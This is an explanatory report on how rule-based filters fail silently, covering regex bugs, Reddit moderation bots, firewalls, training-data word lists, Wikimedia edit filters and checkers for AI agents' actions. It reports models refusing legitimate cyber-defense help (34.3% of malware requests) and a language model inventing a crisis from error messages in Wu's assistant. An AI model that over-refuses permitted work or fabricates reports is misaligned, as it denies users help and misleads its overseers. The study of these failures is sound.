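*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested how far more rules can close the gap, using software that checks an agent's actions before the agent carries them out. For each action, the software returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, send to a person, or block.

The test cases were 189 agent actions, including shell commands, database queries, cloud operations and software installations. They mixed harmless actions with malicious ones that looked similar. For example, an engineer fixing a fault and a thief may use the same command to read a stored password. A second person labeled the cases without seeing the original labels, and the two sets agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

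The software's existing 170 rules chose the right verdict in 48% of the 189 cases. The same rules had scored 95.4% on 630 actions of a more familiar kind. Yang then used separate development examples to write more rules for cloud services and for the systems that build and run software. These raised accuracy only to 56%, or about 15 more correct verdicts.

Yang concludes that no number of rules can detect threats that depend on intent. The main evidence is that three of the eight categories did not improve: databases, software packages, and monitoring tasks with many harmless look-alikes.

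The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Yang's results table also labels two other categories as dependent on intent, and both improved, with network traffic rising from 52% to 65% and build systems from 36% to 48%. The pack was aimed at cloud and build systems, so databases may have failed to improve partly because it contained few rules for them. There was also a real gain that overall accuracy doesn't show. The share of dangerous actions that received only a warning or no objection fell from 53% to 33%, while the share of harmless actions that the rules objected to stayed at 22%.

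Language models did much better on the same 189 actions, with the three strongest scoring roughly 84% to 85%. Most of the cases must therefore have contained some clue to the right verdict, even if it was hard to express as a pattern.

The logical part of Yang's argument doesn't depend on these numbers. If the engineer and the thief type the same command, a rule that checks only the command must treat them alike. The short link in the first section poses the same problem, because its text stays the same while its destination changes.

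An auditor can distinguish a bug from a limit by looking for two situations in which the rule receives the same input but the right decisions differ. If they exist, no change to the pattern will get both right. The rule needs more information, such as who is asking or where the data will go, or it has to refer the action to a person. If the inputs differ, a better rule could in principle tell the situations apart, though it may take more patterns than anyone wants to maintain.

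## How common are these bugs, and which way do they err?

The answer depends on whether a researcher counts faulty patterns, faulty rule sets or wrong decisions. It also depends on which errors the researcher could see, and most of the available data cover errors in only one direction.

### Bugs that developers found and fixed

A detailed count comes from ordinary software. For *An Empirical Study on Regular Expression Bugs* (2020), Wang, Brown and colleagues searched the public projects of Apache, Mozilla, Google and Facebook for accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) with "regex" or "regular expression" in the title or description. They included only pull requests from before February 2019, in projects written mainly in Java, JavaScript or Python.

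The search found 664 pull requests. The researchers read them and kept the 350 that changed a pattern or the code's use of a regex function. Six of these dealt with more than one problem, which brought the total to 356 bugs. Two of them then sorted the bugs by cause and effect, using what the developers had written in the pull request or a linked bug report as the ground truth.

| Where the cause lay | Bugs | What was wrong |
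|---|---|---|
| The pattern | 218 | 165 had the wrong matching behavior, 8 were malformed, and 45 worked but were slow, unnecessary or badly written |
| The regex function | 33 | 6 gave wrong results, and 27 had other weaknesses, such as repeated work or unhandled errors |
| Other code | 105 | The pattern was part of the solution, often in a new feature |

"Bug" is a generous word for some of these. A pattern or function gave the wrong result in only 171 of the 356 cases.

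The 165 patterns with wrong matching behavior split as follows:

- 102 rejected valid strings (under-match).
- 36 accepted invalid strings (over-match).
- 17 did both.
- 9 extracted the wrong part of the text.
- 1 was unclear.

Only 8 patterns were malformed, so the great majority of the faulty ones would not cause the engine to raise an error. But developers probably fix most malformed patterns before sharing the code, which would make such patterns rare in this sample.

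The two main causes of the 165 bugs were wrong escapes and changes in requirements. A pattern in the second group may have been correct when its author wrote it, but the inputs changed and nobody updated it.

Misused functions account for 9.3% of the 356 bugs, but only six of these misuses, less than 2% of all the bugs, gave wrong results. One of the six involved JavaScript's global flag, `g`. A pattern with this flag stores the position where its last match ended, and the function `test` starts the next search from there. If a blocklist reuses the pattern `/free nitro/g` for every message, and three people in a row post just "free nitro", the rule catches the first message, misses the second and catches the third.

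*Demystifying Regular Expression Bugs*, the extended version of the study, also found that 182 of the 356 fixes (51%) came without any change to the project's tests. The share was about the same for patterns with wrong matching behavior, at 86 of 165. Those patterns may already have had tests, since in at least one case an existing test had revealed the bug. Regex fixes may even include test changes more often than average, because an earlier study found such changes in only 33% of pull requests in general.

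### Do patterns err on the strict side?

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers write patterns that are too constrained three times as often as ones that are too relaxed, based on counts of 102 and 36, a ratio of 2.8.

However, the sample contains only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed. Many patterns in ordinary software check the form of an input, such as an email address. If the pattern is too strict, a person with a valid address can't sign up and may complain. If it is too loose, it accepts a malformed address, and the person who typed it has no reason to complain.

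Suppose developers find and fix 60% of the too-strict patterns but only 10% of the too-loose ones. These percentages are invented for illustration. Dividing each observed number by its share gives the true totals:

- Too strict: 102 ÷ 0.60 = 170
- Too loose: 36 ÷ 0.10 = 360

There would then be twice as many too-loose patterns, even though the fixes suggest the opposite.

Too-loose patterns would be more common than too-strict ones if developers were more than 2.8 times as likely to fix a too-strict pattern as a too-loose one. Counting the 17 patterns that erred both ways on both sides gives 119 too-strict and 53 too-loose patterns, which lowers the threshold to about 2.2. The sample doesn't show the real ratio of fix rates, because a bug that nobody fixes leaves no pull request.

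The figures of 102 and 36 are weak evidence by themselves, but there are other reasons to think the conclusion could be right. Requirements often grow when they change, and an old pattern becomes too strict even though nobody has edited it. The study also cites earlier research in which developers preferred a conservative pattern to a liberal one.

The conclusion also doesn't carry over directly to safety rules, because a blocklist pattern that is too strict matches too little and lets too much through. People whose messages are wrongly blocked may object, but spammers won't report the spam that gets past. A study of fixed bugs in blocklists would therefore probably find mostly over-matches, whatever the true balance.

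Nor do the 356 bugs say how common faulty patterns are, since the researchers didn't count the patterns that worked.

### Moderation bots on Reddit

Volunteers moderate Reddit's forums, called subreddits, with the help of bots such as AutoModerator, which can remove comments that contain certain keywords. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.3 million decisions to remove or approve content in 24 subreddits over five years ending in November 2022. Bots made 44% of these decisions. The subreddits had all chosen to publish their moderation logs, and most were political or controversial.

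The researchers called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposing actions on the same comment, and treated the last action as correct. Disputed cases contained 13.5% of all actions, and 46% of those actions were in cases involving a bot. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the comment 95% of the time. In 93% of the cases where a bot acted first and a person last, the person approved the comment directly after the bot removed it.

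Alipour and colleagues also write that bots produce 87% of the disputes, which is hard to reconcile with the 46%. The other totals give a rough upper limit of about 14% on the share of bot actions that people disputed. Bots took about 1.88 million actions, and the disputed cases involving a bot contained about 267,000 actions, including those by people.

Some of the reversals corrected clear over-matches. AutoModerator removed a comment containing "entrenched" because a rule against transgender topics matched the letters "tren". It removed another because its author called themselves a "europoor", which was on a list of racist terms.

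But a reversal doesn't always mean a rule was wrong. According to one bot notice in the data, its subreddit was filtering all comments by default. In such a subreddit, every comment a moderator lets through looks like a corrected mistake, even though the rule is doing what its author wanted.

A removal that nobody disputes can still be a mistake. In the political subreddits, AutoModerator removed comments such as "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot..." for containing an insult, and moderators rarely objected. They may have agreed with the removals or never looked at them.

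The logs have no entry for a bad comment that a bot ignored and no person acted on, so we can't use them to count how many the bots missed. The finding that bots remove too much therefore describes the errors people corrected, and doesn't establish whether over-matches outnumber under-matches.

Even where a moderator has acted, the decision is an imperfect guide to the correct answer. *Watch Your Language* (2023) compared moderation decisions by GPT-3.5, a language model, with those of moderators on the subreddit r/worldnews. Two raters reviewed the 244 comments on which the model and the moderators disagreed. Where the model objected to a comment that the moderators had left up, the raters sided with the model 48% of the time. One of these comments was a direct insult that clearly broke the subreddit's rules.

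An earlier study, *On Positive Moderation Decisions* (Samory, 2021), gives error rates in both directions, but for trained classifiers instead of hand-written rules. Samory trained simple classifiers on data from 49 subreddits to tell removed comments from comments that no moderator had reviewed, then tested them on equal numbers of removed comments and comments that moderators had explicitly approved. The classifiers recognized only 46% of the approved comments, so they would have removed more than half of what moderators wanted to keep. Overall accuracy was 58%, which means they caught roughly 70% of the removed comments.

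These rates don't apply to keyword rules. Samory even left out every comment on which moderators had taken conflicting actions, including those where a person overruled a bot. The study is still a useful warning about test data, because the same classifiers had scored 74% when the harmless examples were unreviewed comments, most of which were obviously harmless.

### Firewalls that let too much through

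Wool (2009), in *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, examined 84 firewall rule sets collected between 2003 and 2005 from companies in several industries. Check Point firewalls accounted for 54 of them and Cisco firewalls for 30. Wool's earlier study had covered only 37 rule sets and 12 kinds of error, and most of those errors were specific to Check Point. The 2009 study covered 36 kinds that can occur on any firewall.

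The errors were common:

- In 42% of the firewalls, the rules let outsiders reach Microsoft's file-sharing and related services, a frequent target of attacks.
- Over 60% had a rule that allowed some machines to send any kind of traffic to any destination.
- Over 80% let more than 256 addresses send email directly to the outside, although only mail servers should normally do so.

Wool didn't know what each company wanted its firewall to do, so he judged the rules against general security guidelines. Some of the errors are therefore debatable. He notes that direct outgoing email may be fine in a small company without its own mail server. An administrator may also have opened a service on purpose, and then the rule is unwise but does what the administrator intended.

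More complex rule sets had more errors. For Check Point firewalls, Wool measured complexity by multiplying the number of rules by the number of network connections and adding the number of named machines and networks. He then fitted a line to the data from both brands:

errors ≈ 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10

For example, a firewall with 100 rules, 4 connections and 600 named machines and networks has a complexity of 1,000, so the formula predicts 14 kinds of error. A firewall ten times as complex would have about 22. The formula gives an auditor a reason to start with the largest rule set, though it doesn't prove that complexity causes mistakes.

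All 36 errors allow too much traffic. A firewall that blocked every connection would have had a perfect score, so the study can't show how often firewalls wrongly block traffic. The errors were probably more common in this sample than in firewalls generally, because the companies had sought out software for auditing their rules, some apparently because they could no longer manage the rules without it. The exact percentages are also too old to describe firewalls today.

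### Word lists that filter training data

C4 is a large collection of web text for training language models. Its creators removed every page that contained any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. A broad list makes sense there because one missing suggestion does little harm. But in C4, a single use of the word "sex" removes a whole page, whatever its topic.

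*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist and found that the list disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups. If the list was meant to remove offensive text, this is evidence of over-matching, but it doesn't show what share of the removed pages were harmless.

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes the list's continued use in mC4, the multilingual successor to C4. The survey also mentions a second rule that became broader in mC4. C4 dropped any line containing "Javascript", because many pages had a warning asking visitors to turn JavaScript on. In mC4, the same word removes the entire page, even if the page is a programming tutorial.

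A more recent example shows how much the damage depends on the topic. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran several collections of text through common training-data filters. C4's word list rejected about half the pages in one collection because they discussed sexual selection, the part of evolutionary theory about competition for mates. That rate can't be generalized to the web as a whole, where few pages are about this subject.

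Lists of web addresses have the same problem. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes how a team built a collection of web text for the Falcon language models. The team started with a blocklist intended for universities, which contained 4.6 million addresses. In a test on 832 million pages, it matched 6.04 million, or 0.73%. The team then checked by hand every entry that had matched more than 4,000 pages and found that some were harmless, including pop culture news sites and blogging platforms.

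There were fewer than 100 such sites, about 0.002% of the list. An auditor who drew a few hundred entries at random would almost certainly have found none of them. Yet these sites accounted for a significant portion of the removed pages, because each had thousands of pages. The developers found them by looking first at the entries with the most matches. They didn't check entries with fewer matches or measure how many unwanted pages the list let through.

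### Refusal phrases in safety tests

The best data on errors in both directions come from tests of language models, where researchers can check a list of refusal phrases by having people read a sample of the replies.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested whether 32 models would refuse to design toxins. Two annotators labeled 200 of the replies, and the researchers compared these labels with the results of a phrase list from HarmBench, a widely used safety test. The annotators found 94 refusals, and the list missed 41 of them (44%). It wrongly flagged 4 of the 106 other replies as refusals (4%), so 93% of its flags were correct. Overall, the list made the models appear to refuse much less often than they did.

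The patterns used to detect refusals in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) seem to have erred in the opposite direction, flagging too many replies. The study covered 2,390 conversations in which students asked language models for help during a cyber defense competition. Three authors labeled 200 replies, and the patterns matched their majority label on 80% of them. However, the patterns flagged 50% of the replies as refusals, compared with 35% by majority label.

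The patterns flagged 100 replies as refusals and the people flagged 70, so the patterns made 30 more false alarms than misses. They made 40 errors in total, which means 35 false alarms and 5 misses. The patterns therefore missed 7% of the refusals and wrongly flagged 27% of the other replies.

The pattern `could be (used|misused) for` was meant to catch warnings about misuse, but it also raises a false alarm on a helpful reply explaining that a suspicious program "could be used for" stealing passwords. Such errors may be more common for some tasks than others. The study found that models refused 34.3% of requests about malware and none about log analysis, and the patterns could account for part of that difference.

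Campbell and colleagues may be wrong to conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds. They describe the 200 replies as a random sample, but the patterns flagged half of these and only 12.2% of the full 2,390. A simple random sample would have contained about 24 flagged replies, not 100. The researchers may have picked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged replies.

If so, about 102 of the 291 replies the patterns flagged in the full set were not refusals (a false-alarm share of 35%), and about 105 of the 2,099 replies they left unflagged were refusals (a miss rate of 5%). These errors would nearly cancel out, so the reported refusal rate would be about right instead of too high.

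| | Refusals missed | Other replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues, sample of 200 | 7% | 27% |
| The same, scaled to all 2,390 replies | 36% | 5% |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, sample of 200 | 44% | 4% |

The scaled estimate is close to the result for the HarmBench list, although the unscaled rates pointed in the opposite direction. Five misses are too few for a precise estimate, and the explanation for the even split is a guess. Still, the example shows why an auditor needs to know how researchers chose a sample before concluding which way the errors lean.

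Other studies checked only the replies that a list had flagged. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias about nationalities, confirmed by hand that 63 of 67 flagged replies (94%) in one part of its data were refusals, but the rate varied widely between models. All 63 came from Llama 3.1, while Gemma 3 and Mistral had one flagged reply each, and both were false alarms.

All four false alarms had the phrase in the middle of a long answer. Requiring the phrase at the beginning would have removed them, but it would also have missed 9 of the 63 real refusals. The pattern also missed one reply because of the style of the reply's apostrophe. That reply was not a refusal, but the same bug could cause the pattern to miss a real one.

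*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports an even lower error rate for a keyword list that detected when a model declined to answer an unanswerable question. A language model helped label the 4,500 replies, and the first author reviewed the uncertain ones. The list flagged 751 replies, 4 of them wrongly, which is 0.09% of all replies but 0.53% of the flagged ones. None of the review's three categories was for refusals that the list had missed.

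*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared phrase matching with the labels of three authors. Phrase matching agreed with those labels on 90.0% of replies, and WildGuard, a trained classifier, agreed on 96.3%. The comparison left out replies the authors disagreed on, which probably made the task easier for both methods. The 90.0% figure combines false alarms and misses, so it doesn't show which way phrase matching errs.

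### Which figures can be compared?

The table lists what each study with usable counts measured. An over-match in a firewall's allow rule lets in traffic that the rule should not allow, but in the other filters it removes or flags something harmless.

| Rules | Who or what judged | Over-match | Under-match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regexes in software (Wang and colleagues) | Developers' reports | 36 fixed bugs | 102 fixed bugs |
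| Reddit bots (Alipour and colleagues) | The last moderator to act | At most about 14% of bot actions disputed | Not measured |
| Firewalls (Wool) | Security guidelines | Over 60% of rule sets had an "any service to anywhere" rule | Not measured |
| Address blocklist (*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*) | The developers | Fewer than 100 harmless sites found | Not measured |
| HarmBench phrases (*A Blind Spot in Alignment*) | Two annotators | 4 of 106 non-refusals | 41 of 94 refusals |
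| Refusal patterns (Campbell and colleagues) | Three of the authors | 35 of 130 non-refusals | 5 of 70 refusals |
| Refusal phrases (*Refusal Is Not Scored*) | Hand coding | 4 of 67 flagged replies | Not measured |

Error rates in both directions can be compared only for the HarmBench phrases and the patterns from the cyber defense study, and even that comparison depends on the sampling. The share of flagged replies that were real refusals is available for more lists, but it depends on how common refusals are in the data. A list that wrongly flags 4% of ordinary replies looks accurate when half of all replies are refusals, but most of its flags are wrong when only 1 reply in 100 is a refusal.

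The percentages for firewalls and Reddit aren't directly comparable. A firewall counts as faulty if it has one bad rule, even if no attacker ever exploits it, while one keyword can cause a Reddit bot to make thousands of wrong decisions.

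## How long do these bugs last, and why does nobody notice?

Nobody knows how long a typical silent specification bug lasts, because a bug's duration can be measured only after somebody finds it. The best-documented cases come from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and discusses faults in a public bug tracker, Phabricator. Three of its edit filters failed for about eight weeks, three weeks and less than one week.

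### A comma that switched filters off

Wikimedia Commons, the image library, has a filter, Filter 31, that blocks copies of certain known files. On 26 November 2016, a bot that was copying photographs from another website uploaded "Chrysanthemum.jpg", a stock picture from Windows 7. The filter should have matched the file's digital fingerprint, but the upload went through.

The volunteer who reported this in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Some abuse filters can be bypassed (never match any actions)* (2016) was puzzled because Commons was still refusing other uploads, and an identical filter on the volunteer's own computer caught the picture every time. The difference was the parser, the part of the engine that reads a filter's text and works out its structure. Commons had received a new parser on 17 October, and most other wikis on 16 November. Engineers restored the old one around 14 December,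 so filter 31 had been broken for up to eight weeks.

The discussion in Wikimedia Phabricator's *AbuseFilterCachingParser fails to parse filters with trailing comma in function calls* traced the failure to lines like this one:

`contains_any('foobar', 'foo', 'bar',)`

The function checks whether the first text contains any of the others. Nothing follows the last comma, so the old parser read an extra, empty item there, which the function ignored. The new parser treated the comma as a syntax error and never ran the filter. The engineer who found the cause wrote, "I've expected this to fail more loudly than silently failing open." A developer later noted that filter failures went only to a server log, so the volunteers who maintained the filters couldn't distinguish a filter that couldn't run from one with nothing to catch.

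At first the engineers couldn't say which other filters had failed. Once they knew the cause, they used a regex to search every wiki's database for active filters with a comma just before a closing parenthesis, and found 53 on 32 wikis. The author of two of these filters pointed out that they were false matches, because the comma was inside a pattern and did no harm.

One engineer suggested rerunning the filters on everything that had happened in the meantime. No tool for this existed, and building one would have taken about a week. The tool could only have labeled past edits, since it was too late to refuse them, and another participant objected that many of the important filters refuse uploads or new pages, which can't be labeled afterwards. They dropped the idea. The engineers also planned to send each of the 32 wikis a list of its affected filters, but the person who proposed this forgot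 over the holidays and then decided that a notice in Wikimedia's technical newsletter was enough.

### A filter that matched the empty string

The second case comes from the South Azerbaijani Wikipedia (azb). One of its filters had a group of alternatives with a vertical bar before the first one, as in `(|spam|scam)`. The extra bar adds an empty alternative. Every text contains the empty string, so a search for the pattern always succeeds.

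*Automatically disabled AbuseFilter rule is not really disabled* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2017) describes a filter that, from 22 July 2017, blocked anyone with fewer than 500 edits from editing a Wikimedia site. The filter also covered talk pages, so the people it blocked couldn't complain there. It also stopped the software from creating local accounts for visitors from other Wikimedia sites. One such visitor, who couldn't log in as a result, reported the problem on 13 August, 22 days after it began.

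The interface showed that this filter was matching 12% of all actions, and displayed a warning that the software had "automatically disabled" it for exceeding a limit of 5%. An administrator who read the warning would reasonably have concluded that the problem was over. But the filter was still refusing edits every minute, because the safety mechanism only stops certain severe actions, such as blocking a user.

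Users had been reporting this false message for years. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AbuseFilter throttled filter error message is confusing* began in 2013 with a filter on the Portuguese Wikipedia, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Abusefilter claims it has disabled itself but is still on and filtering* (2015) made a similar complaint about Commons. Developers rewrote the message only after the azb case, four years after the first report. The new message named the actions that had stopped.

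According to a later discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, the safety mechanism also responds only when a filter that somebody changed in the past day matches too large a share of edits. A filter that suddenly matches nothing doesn't trigger it, so it couldn't have helped with the trailing comma.

### A filter that matched every edit

English Wikipedia began using edit filters in March 2009. Within days, administrators made mistakes that produced a filter every edit triggered, according to Aude's article *Abuse Filter* in the volunteers' newspaper The Signpost. The filter stripped 200 users of "autoconfirmed" status, which gives accounts a few rights that newcomers lack, before someone disabled it. The software's "mass revert" feature restored the status to all of them.

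The filters were running by 18 March, and readers were commenting on Aude's article by 24 March, so the fault appeared and was repaired within a week. Aude doesn't say who noticed, but a filter that every edit triggers also affects the people who know how to turn it off. On azb, the filter exempted anyone with 500 edits, which probably included everyone who could have repaired it. Discourse's exemption for staff creates the same problem, because administrators never trigger their own rules.

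| | Commons, 2016 | azb, 2017 | English Wikipedia, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Under-match | Over-match | Over-match |
| Duration | Up to eight weeks | At least 22 days | Less than a week |
| Who suffered | The site, which received unwanted files | New and anonymous users | 200 users who lost a status |
| Who could easily see it | Nobody | The people it blocked | Anyone who edited |
| Log of affected actions | No | Yes | Yes |
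| Could anyone undo it? | Only by finding and deleting each file | Only if the users tried their edits again | Yes, all at once |

### Which errors draw complaints?

People can complain about a faulty rule only if they know that something went wrong and can reach someone able to change the rule. On a forum with a blocklist, a user whose post is wrongly blocked usually meets both conditions. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) describes a 2016 discussion about an obscene remark by Donald Trump. AutoModerator flagged posts for quoting the remark, and frustrated users had to ask the moderators to reinstate them. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) notes that moderators regularly deal with such complaints.

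When a rule lets spam through, any complaint has to come from readers, who don't know that a rule was supposed to stop it. They can report the post, but the moderator who removes it may never ask why the rule missed it. On the forum r/unpopularopinion, moderators review posts that users or the bot have reported, according to *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019). If the bot misses a post and no user reports it, moderators never review it.

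With an allowlist, users complain when the rule fails to match legitimate input, and an easy remedy is to broaden the rule, as in the OpenCode report about the src folder. If the new rule is too broad, the agent goes ahead and the user sees nothing unusual. Complaints therefore tend to make both kinds of list more permissive. A serious incident can make them stricter, but only after the harm has happened.

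Some rules can match too much or too little without anyone complaining. When a word list removes a web page from a language model's training data, the page's author never finds out. A list of refusal phrases can also miscount a model's replies without anyone reporting the mistake. Errors in these lists can last until a researcher reads a sample by hand.

Even people who know a rule has wronged them may stay quiet. *ModSandbox* (2022) warns that wrong removals can make users leave a community, and people who leave don't file reports. Newcomers are especially likely to leave without reporting, since they have little invested in the site and may assume the mistake was theirs. This may partly explain why the azb filter lasted three weeks even though it constantly blocked people.

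### When is a quiet log suspicious?

If nobody complains, a maintainer could still notice that a rule has stopped matching. How soon depends on how often the rule normally matches. Suppose that matches arrive independently at an average rate of λ per week. The probability of seeing none in *t* weeks is then:

P(no matches) = e^(−λ*t*)

If a working rule averages 20 matches a week, the chance of a week with no matches is about 1 in 500 million, so a week without one almost certainly means that something has changed. If a working rule averages one match a month, the chance of eight weeks with no matches is about 16%, and a maintainer would have to wait three months for that chance to fall to 5%. Rules against rare but serious abuse are therefore the hardest to monitor by watching for gaps in matches.

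Real abuse also comes in waves, which makes long quiet periods more common than the formula predicts. Vaseva and Müller-Birn report that Wikipedia's volunteers often stop a filter from warning users or refusing edits once it rarely matches anything. That saves computing time and is usually sensible, but a broken filter looks just like one that is no longer needed. Volunteers could retire it without learning that the abuse had continued.

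### Rules that few people understand

Someone has to understand a rule to see that its behavior is wrong. In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues studied how Reddit's moderators use AutoModerator. They worked as moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others, from forums such as r/politics and r/explainlikeimfive, which have millions of subscribers. They concluded that moderators need audit tools for tuning their rules, a shared collection of tools, and a better division of labor between people and software.

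Moderators tend to add rules one problem at a time. *ModSandbox* cites Jhaver and colleagues' observation that moderators update their rules "as an afterthought", to keep a problem from happening again. On r/unpopularopinion, a change in the forum's own rules led to extensive adjustments to the bot. Each adjustment makes sense to whoever writes it, but later moderators inherit a long file without a record of the incidents that explain it.

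Often only one or two people know the file well. Two moderators were responsible for the bot on r/unpopularopinion. Venkatagiri's *The Case of Reddit Automoderator* (2020) is a student's summary of the interview study, and a reader commented below it that a single person seemed to do most of this work in the forums studied. That is weak evidence, since it is one reader's impression, but it fits the r/unpopularopinion example.

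Wikipedia has more people to maintain its filters, though still not many. In May 2019, the English edition had 154 filter managers, some of whom had marked themselves as inactive, compared with 1,181 administrators two months earlier. Vaseva and Müller-Birn found that its volunteers had created 954 filters by January 2019, of which 201 were active. The patterns of 91 active filters were hidden from the public. This stops vandals from reading a filter and working around it, but it also means that programmers without access can't spot errors such as a missing backslash.

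Wikipedia has one check on growth. The software runs every edit through all active filters, so it limits the total number of conditions it will test, by default to 1,000. A single filter can still be very large. The Portuguese filter with the false warning used 288 conditions, according to the 2013 report on Wikimedia Phabricator. It had matched 2 of the last 3,518 actions. Those numbers don't prove that the filter was wrong, but few people could read 288 conditions and say with confidence what they catch.

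### Silent failures in an AI agent's software

A more recent study, *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), followed one system closely enough to measure how long its failures lasted. The system is a personal assistant that connects language models to WhatsApp and Discord. Wu built it with the help of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and it runs about 40 scheduled jobs on a single Mac. The study covers 22 incidents from April to June 2026 in which something failed while every automatic indicator showed no problem.

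Most of these incidents didn't involve safety rules, but the ways in which errors stayed hidden apply to them too. Wu sorts the incidents into five classes:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the computer's environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A malformed character stopped a monitoring script for 7 days |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran in an unfiltered mode for 5 days |
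| Lost or diluted error message | 5 | A summary left out checks that had crashed and reported that everything had passed |
| Fabrication by a language model | 4 | A model turned error messages into an analysis of an invented crisis at the AI company Hugging Face |
| Skipped step or faulty diagnosis | 8 | Backups failed for 60 days |

The failures stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days, though the paper also mentions a nine-hour outage. Finding a failure typically took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it. The backup failure lasted longest partly because the operating system also denied access to the tools Wu used to investigate it. The tools returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal. The empty filter logs of 2016 were similarly ambiguous.

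A person reading the assistant's messages discovered roughly 70% of the silent failures, for instance by noticing that a daily summary looked shallow or hadn't arrived. The system's 4,286 automatic tests found almost none. Wu acknowledges that this comparison is unfair to the tests, because faults they caught early never became silent incidents and so aren't in the sample.

These figures describe one system with one unusually attentive operator, so they can't be applied to other software. Wu and Claude classified the incidents without an independent check, and Claude also drafted the paper. The durations are probably too short, because the study leaves out failures nobody had found by the time it ended.

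Wu also examined whether the system's 827 automatic checks could have prevented the first 15 incidents. The checks in place before each incident would have fully caught none of them and given a partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15 cases, no check covered that kind of problem. The checks Wu added afterwards would block at least half of the same kind of failure in 13 cases, so the checks were much better at stopping repeats than at catching new kinds of failure.

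Some of the checks only searched the system's files for a required piece of text. Such a check keeps passing as long as the text is there, even if the software starts to treat it differently. Some checks found their search text in their own code. Wu now requires every critical check to verify its target in at least two ways, so a text search alone is no longer enough. A text search would also have missed the failure of filter 31 on Commons, whose text didn't change when the new parser stopped running it.

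Another 67 checks did nothing. The program that ran them looked for their code under one field name, but the code was stored under another, much as a coding agent misses a permission rule when "deny" is misspelled. The program instead ran an empty string, which can never fail, and counted each check as passed. Nobody noticed for months, until Wu deliberately broke something that a new check was supposed to protect and the check still passed.

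## What can a program find by analysing the rules?

Once Wikimedia's engineers knew that a trailing comma could switch off an edit filter, they searched the text of every wiki's filters for ones that might have the bug. This was a simple form of static analysis, which examines rules without running them on real input. More advanced tools can recognize common mistakes, find an input that one pattern matches and another doesn't, or prove that a rule can never take effect.

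### Checkers for known mistakes

CodeQL, which the earlier host-name examples came from, turns a program's source code into a database. Each of its queries searches the database for one kind of mistake.

The query for incomplete host names checks whether a pattern contains a dot followed by a top-level domain such as "com" anywhere except at the very beginning, a test described in GitHub's *Predicate Make::hasTopLevelDomainEnding*. A pattern that passes this test probably describes a host name. Host names contain literal dots, so an unescaped dot in the rest of the name is probably a mistake. The query can therefore flag `^((www|beta).)?example.com` without any information about which hosts the author wanted to permit.

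The query for missing anchors looks for patterns that check a web address but can match anywhere in it. It also covers patterns in which an anchor applies to only one of several alternatives.

GitHub labels each query with a precision, which indicates how many of its warnings are likely to be correct. The label affects who sees the warnings. According to GitHub's *CodeQL query suites*, the default suite contains highly precise queries, and an extended suite adds slightly less precise security queries. For example, one query for C and C++ joined the default suite when GitHub raised its precision to high.

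| Query | Language | Precision | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete host name | JavaScript | High | Default |
| Missing anchor | Go | High | Default |
| Missing anchor | Ruby | Medium | Extended |
| `^` where it can never match | JavaScript | Very high | Neither |
| Pattern that always matches | JavaScript | High | Neither |

A Ruby project with the default settings therefore doesn't get the missing-anchor check, although GitHub warns that Ruby's line-by-line `^` and `$` are dangerous in this kind of rule. The last two queries are precise, but they belong to a larger suite that also covers code quality, so an auditor has to select them. GitHub's *Regular expression always matches* describes search patterns that accept the empty string, the mistake that locked people out of the South Azerbaijani Wikipedia. CodeQL wouldn't have found the Wikipedia filter, though, because it was in the wiki's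 database and CodeQL reads program code.

SonarSource has a similar check for anchors that make a match impossible. Hungerecker, in *Setting the right (regex) boundaries is important*, gives two examples from open-source code. One comes from a file called UserPassword.java:

`^[a-zA-Z][a-zA-Z0-9_.][@.](!#$%&*()-+=^){8,30}$`

The first `$` means the end of the text, but the pattern requires a percent sign after it, so nothing can match. If the program uses this pattern to check new passwords, it rejects all of them.

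Hungerecker explains that a literal `$` or `^` needs a backslash. With the backslashes added, the checker would accept the pattern, but the rule would still be wrong. Whoever wrote it seems to have wanted to match any one of several special characters, which requires square brackets. Because it uses parentheses, the pattern matches the whole sequence instead, so the escaped version would match only a text with at least eight copies of something like `!#$%-=^` in a row. The second example, `.*A^`, has the start-of-text anchor at the end, perhaps because its writer confused `^` with `$`. Hungerecker doesn't report how many such patterns the check found.

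Another SonarSource check measures how complicated a pattern is and warns above a threshold. It can direct an auditor to patterns that people are unlikely to check correctly by eye, but it can't find the bugs in them. Hungerecker's example is a long date pattern that accepts 29 February only in leap years. He recommends using a short pattern to check the format and ordinary code to check that the date exists.

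### Checking that a pattern is valid

Many programs build their patterns from text that somebody types in, which a checker can't examine in advance. Spishak, Dietl and Ernst approached this problem in *A type system for regular expressions* (2012) through Java's type system, which tracks what kind of value each variable holds. Their checker distinguishes text that is certainly a valid pattern from all other text. It warns if a program uses any other text as a pattern, or refers to a group in parentheses that the pattern may not have.

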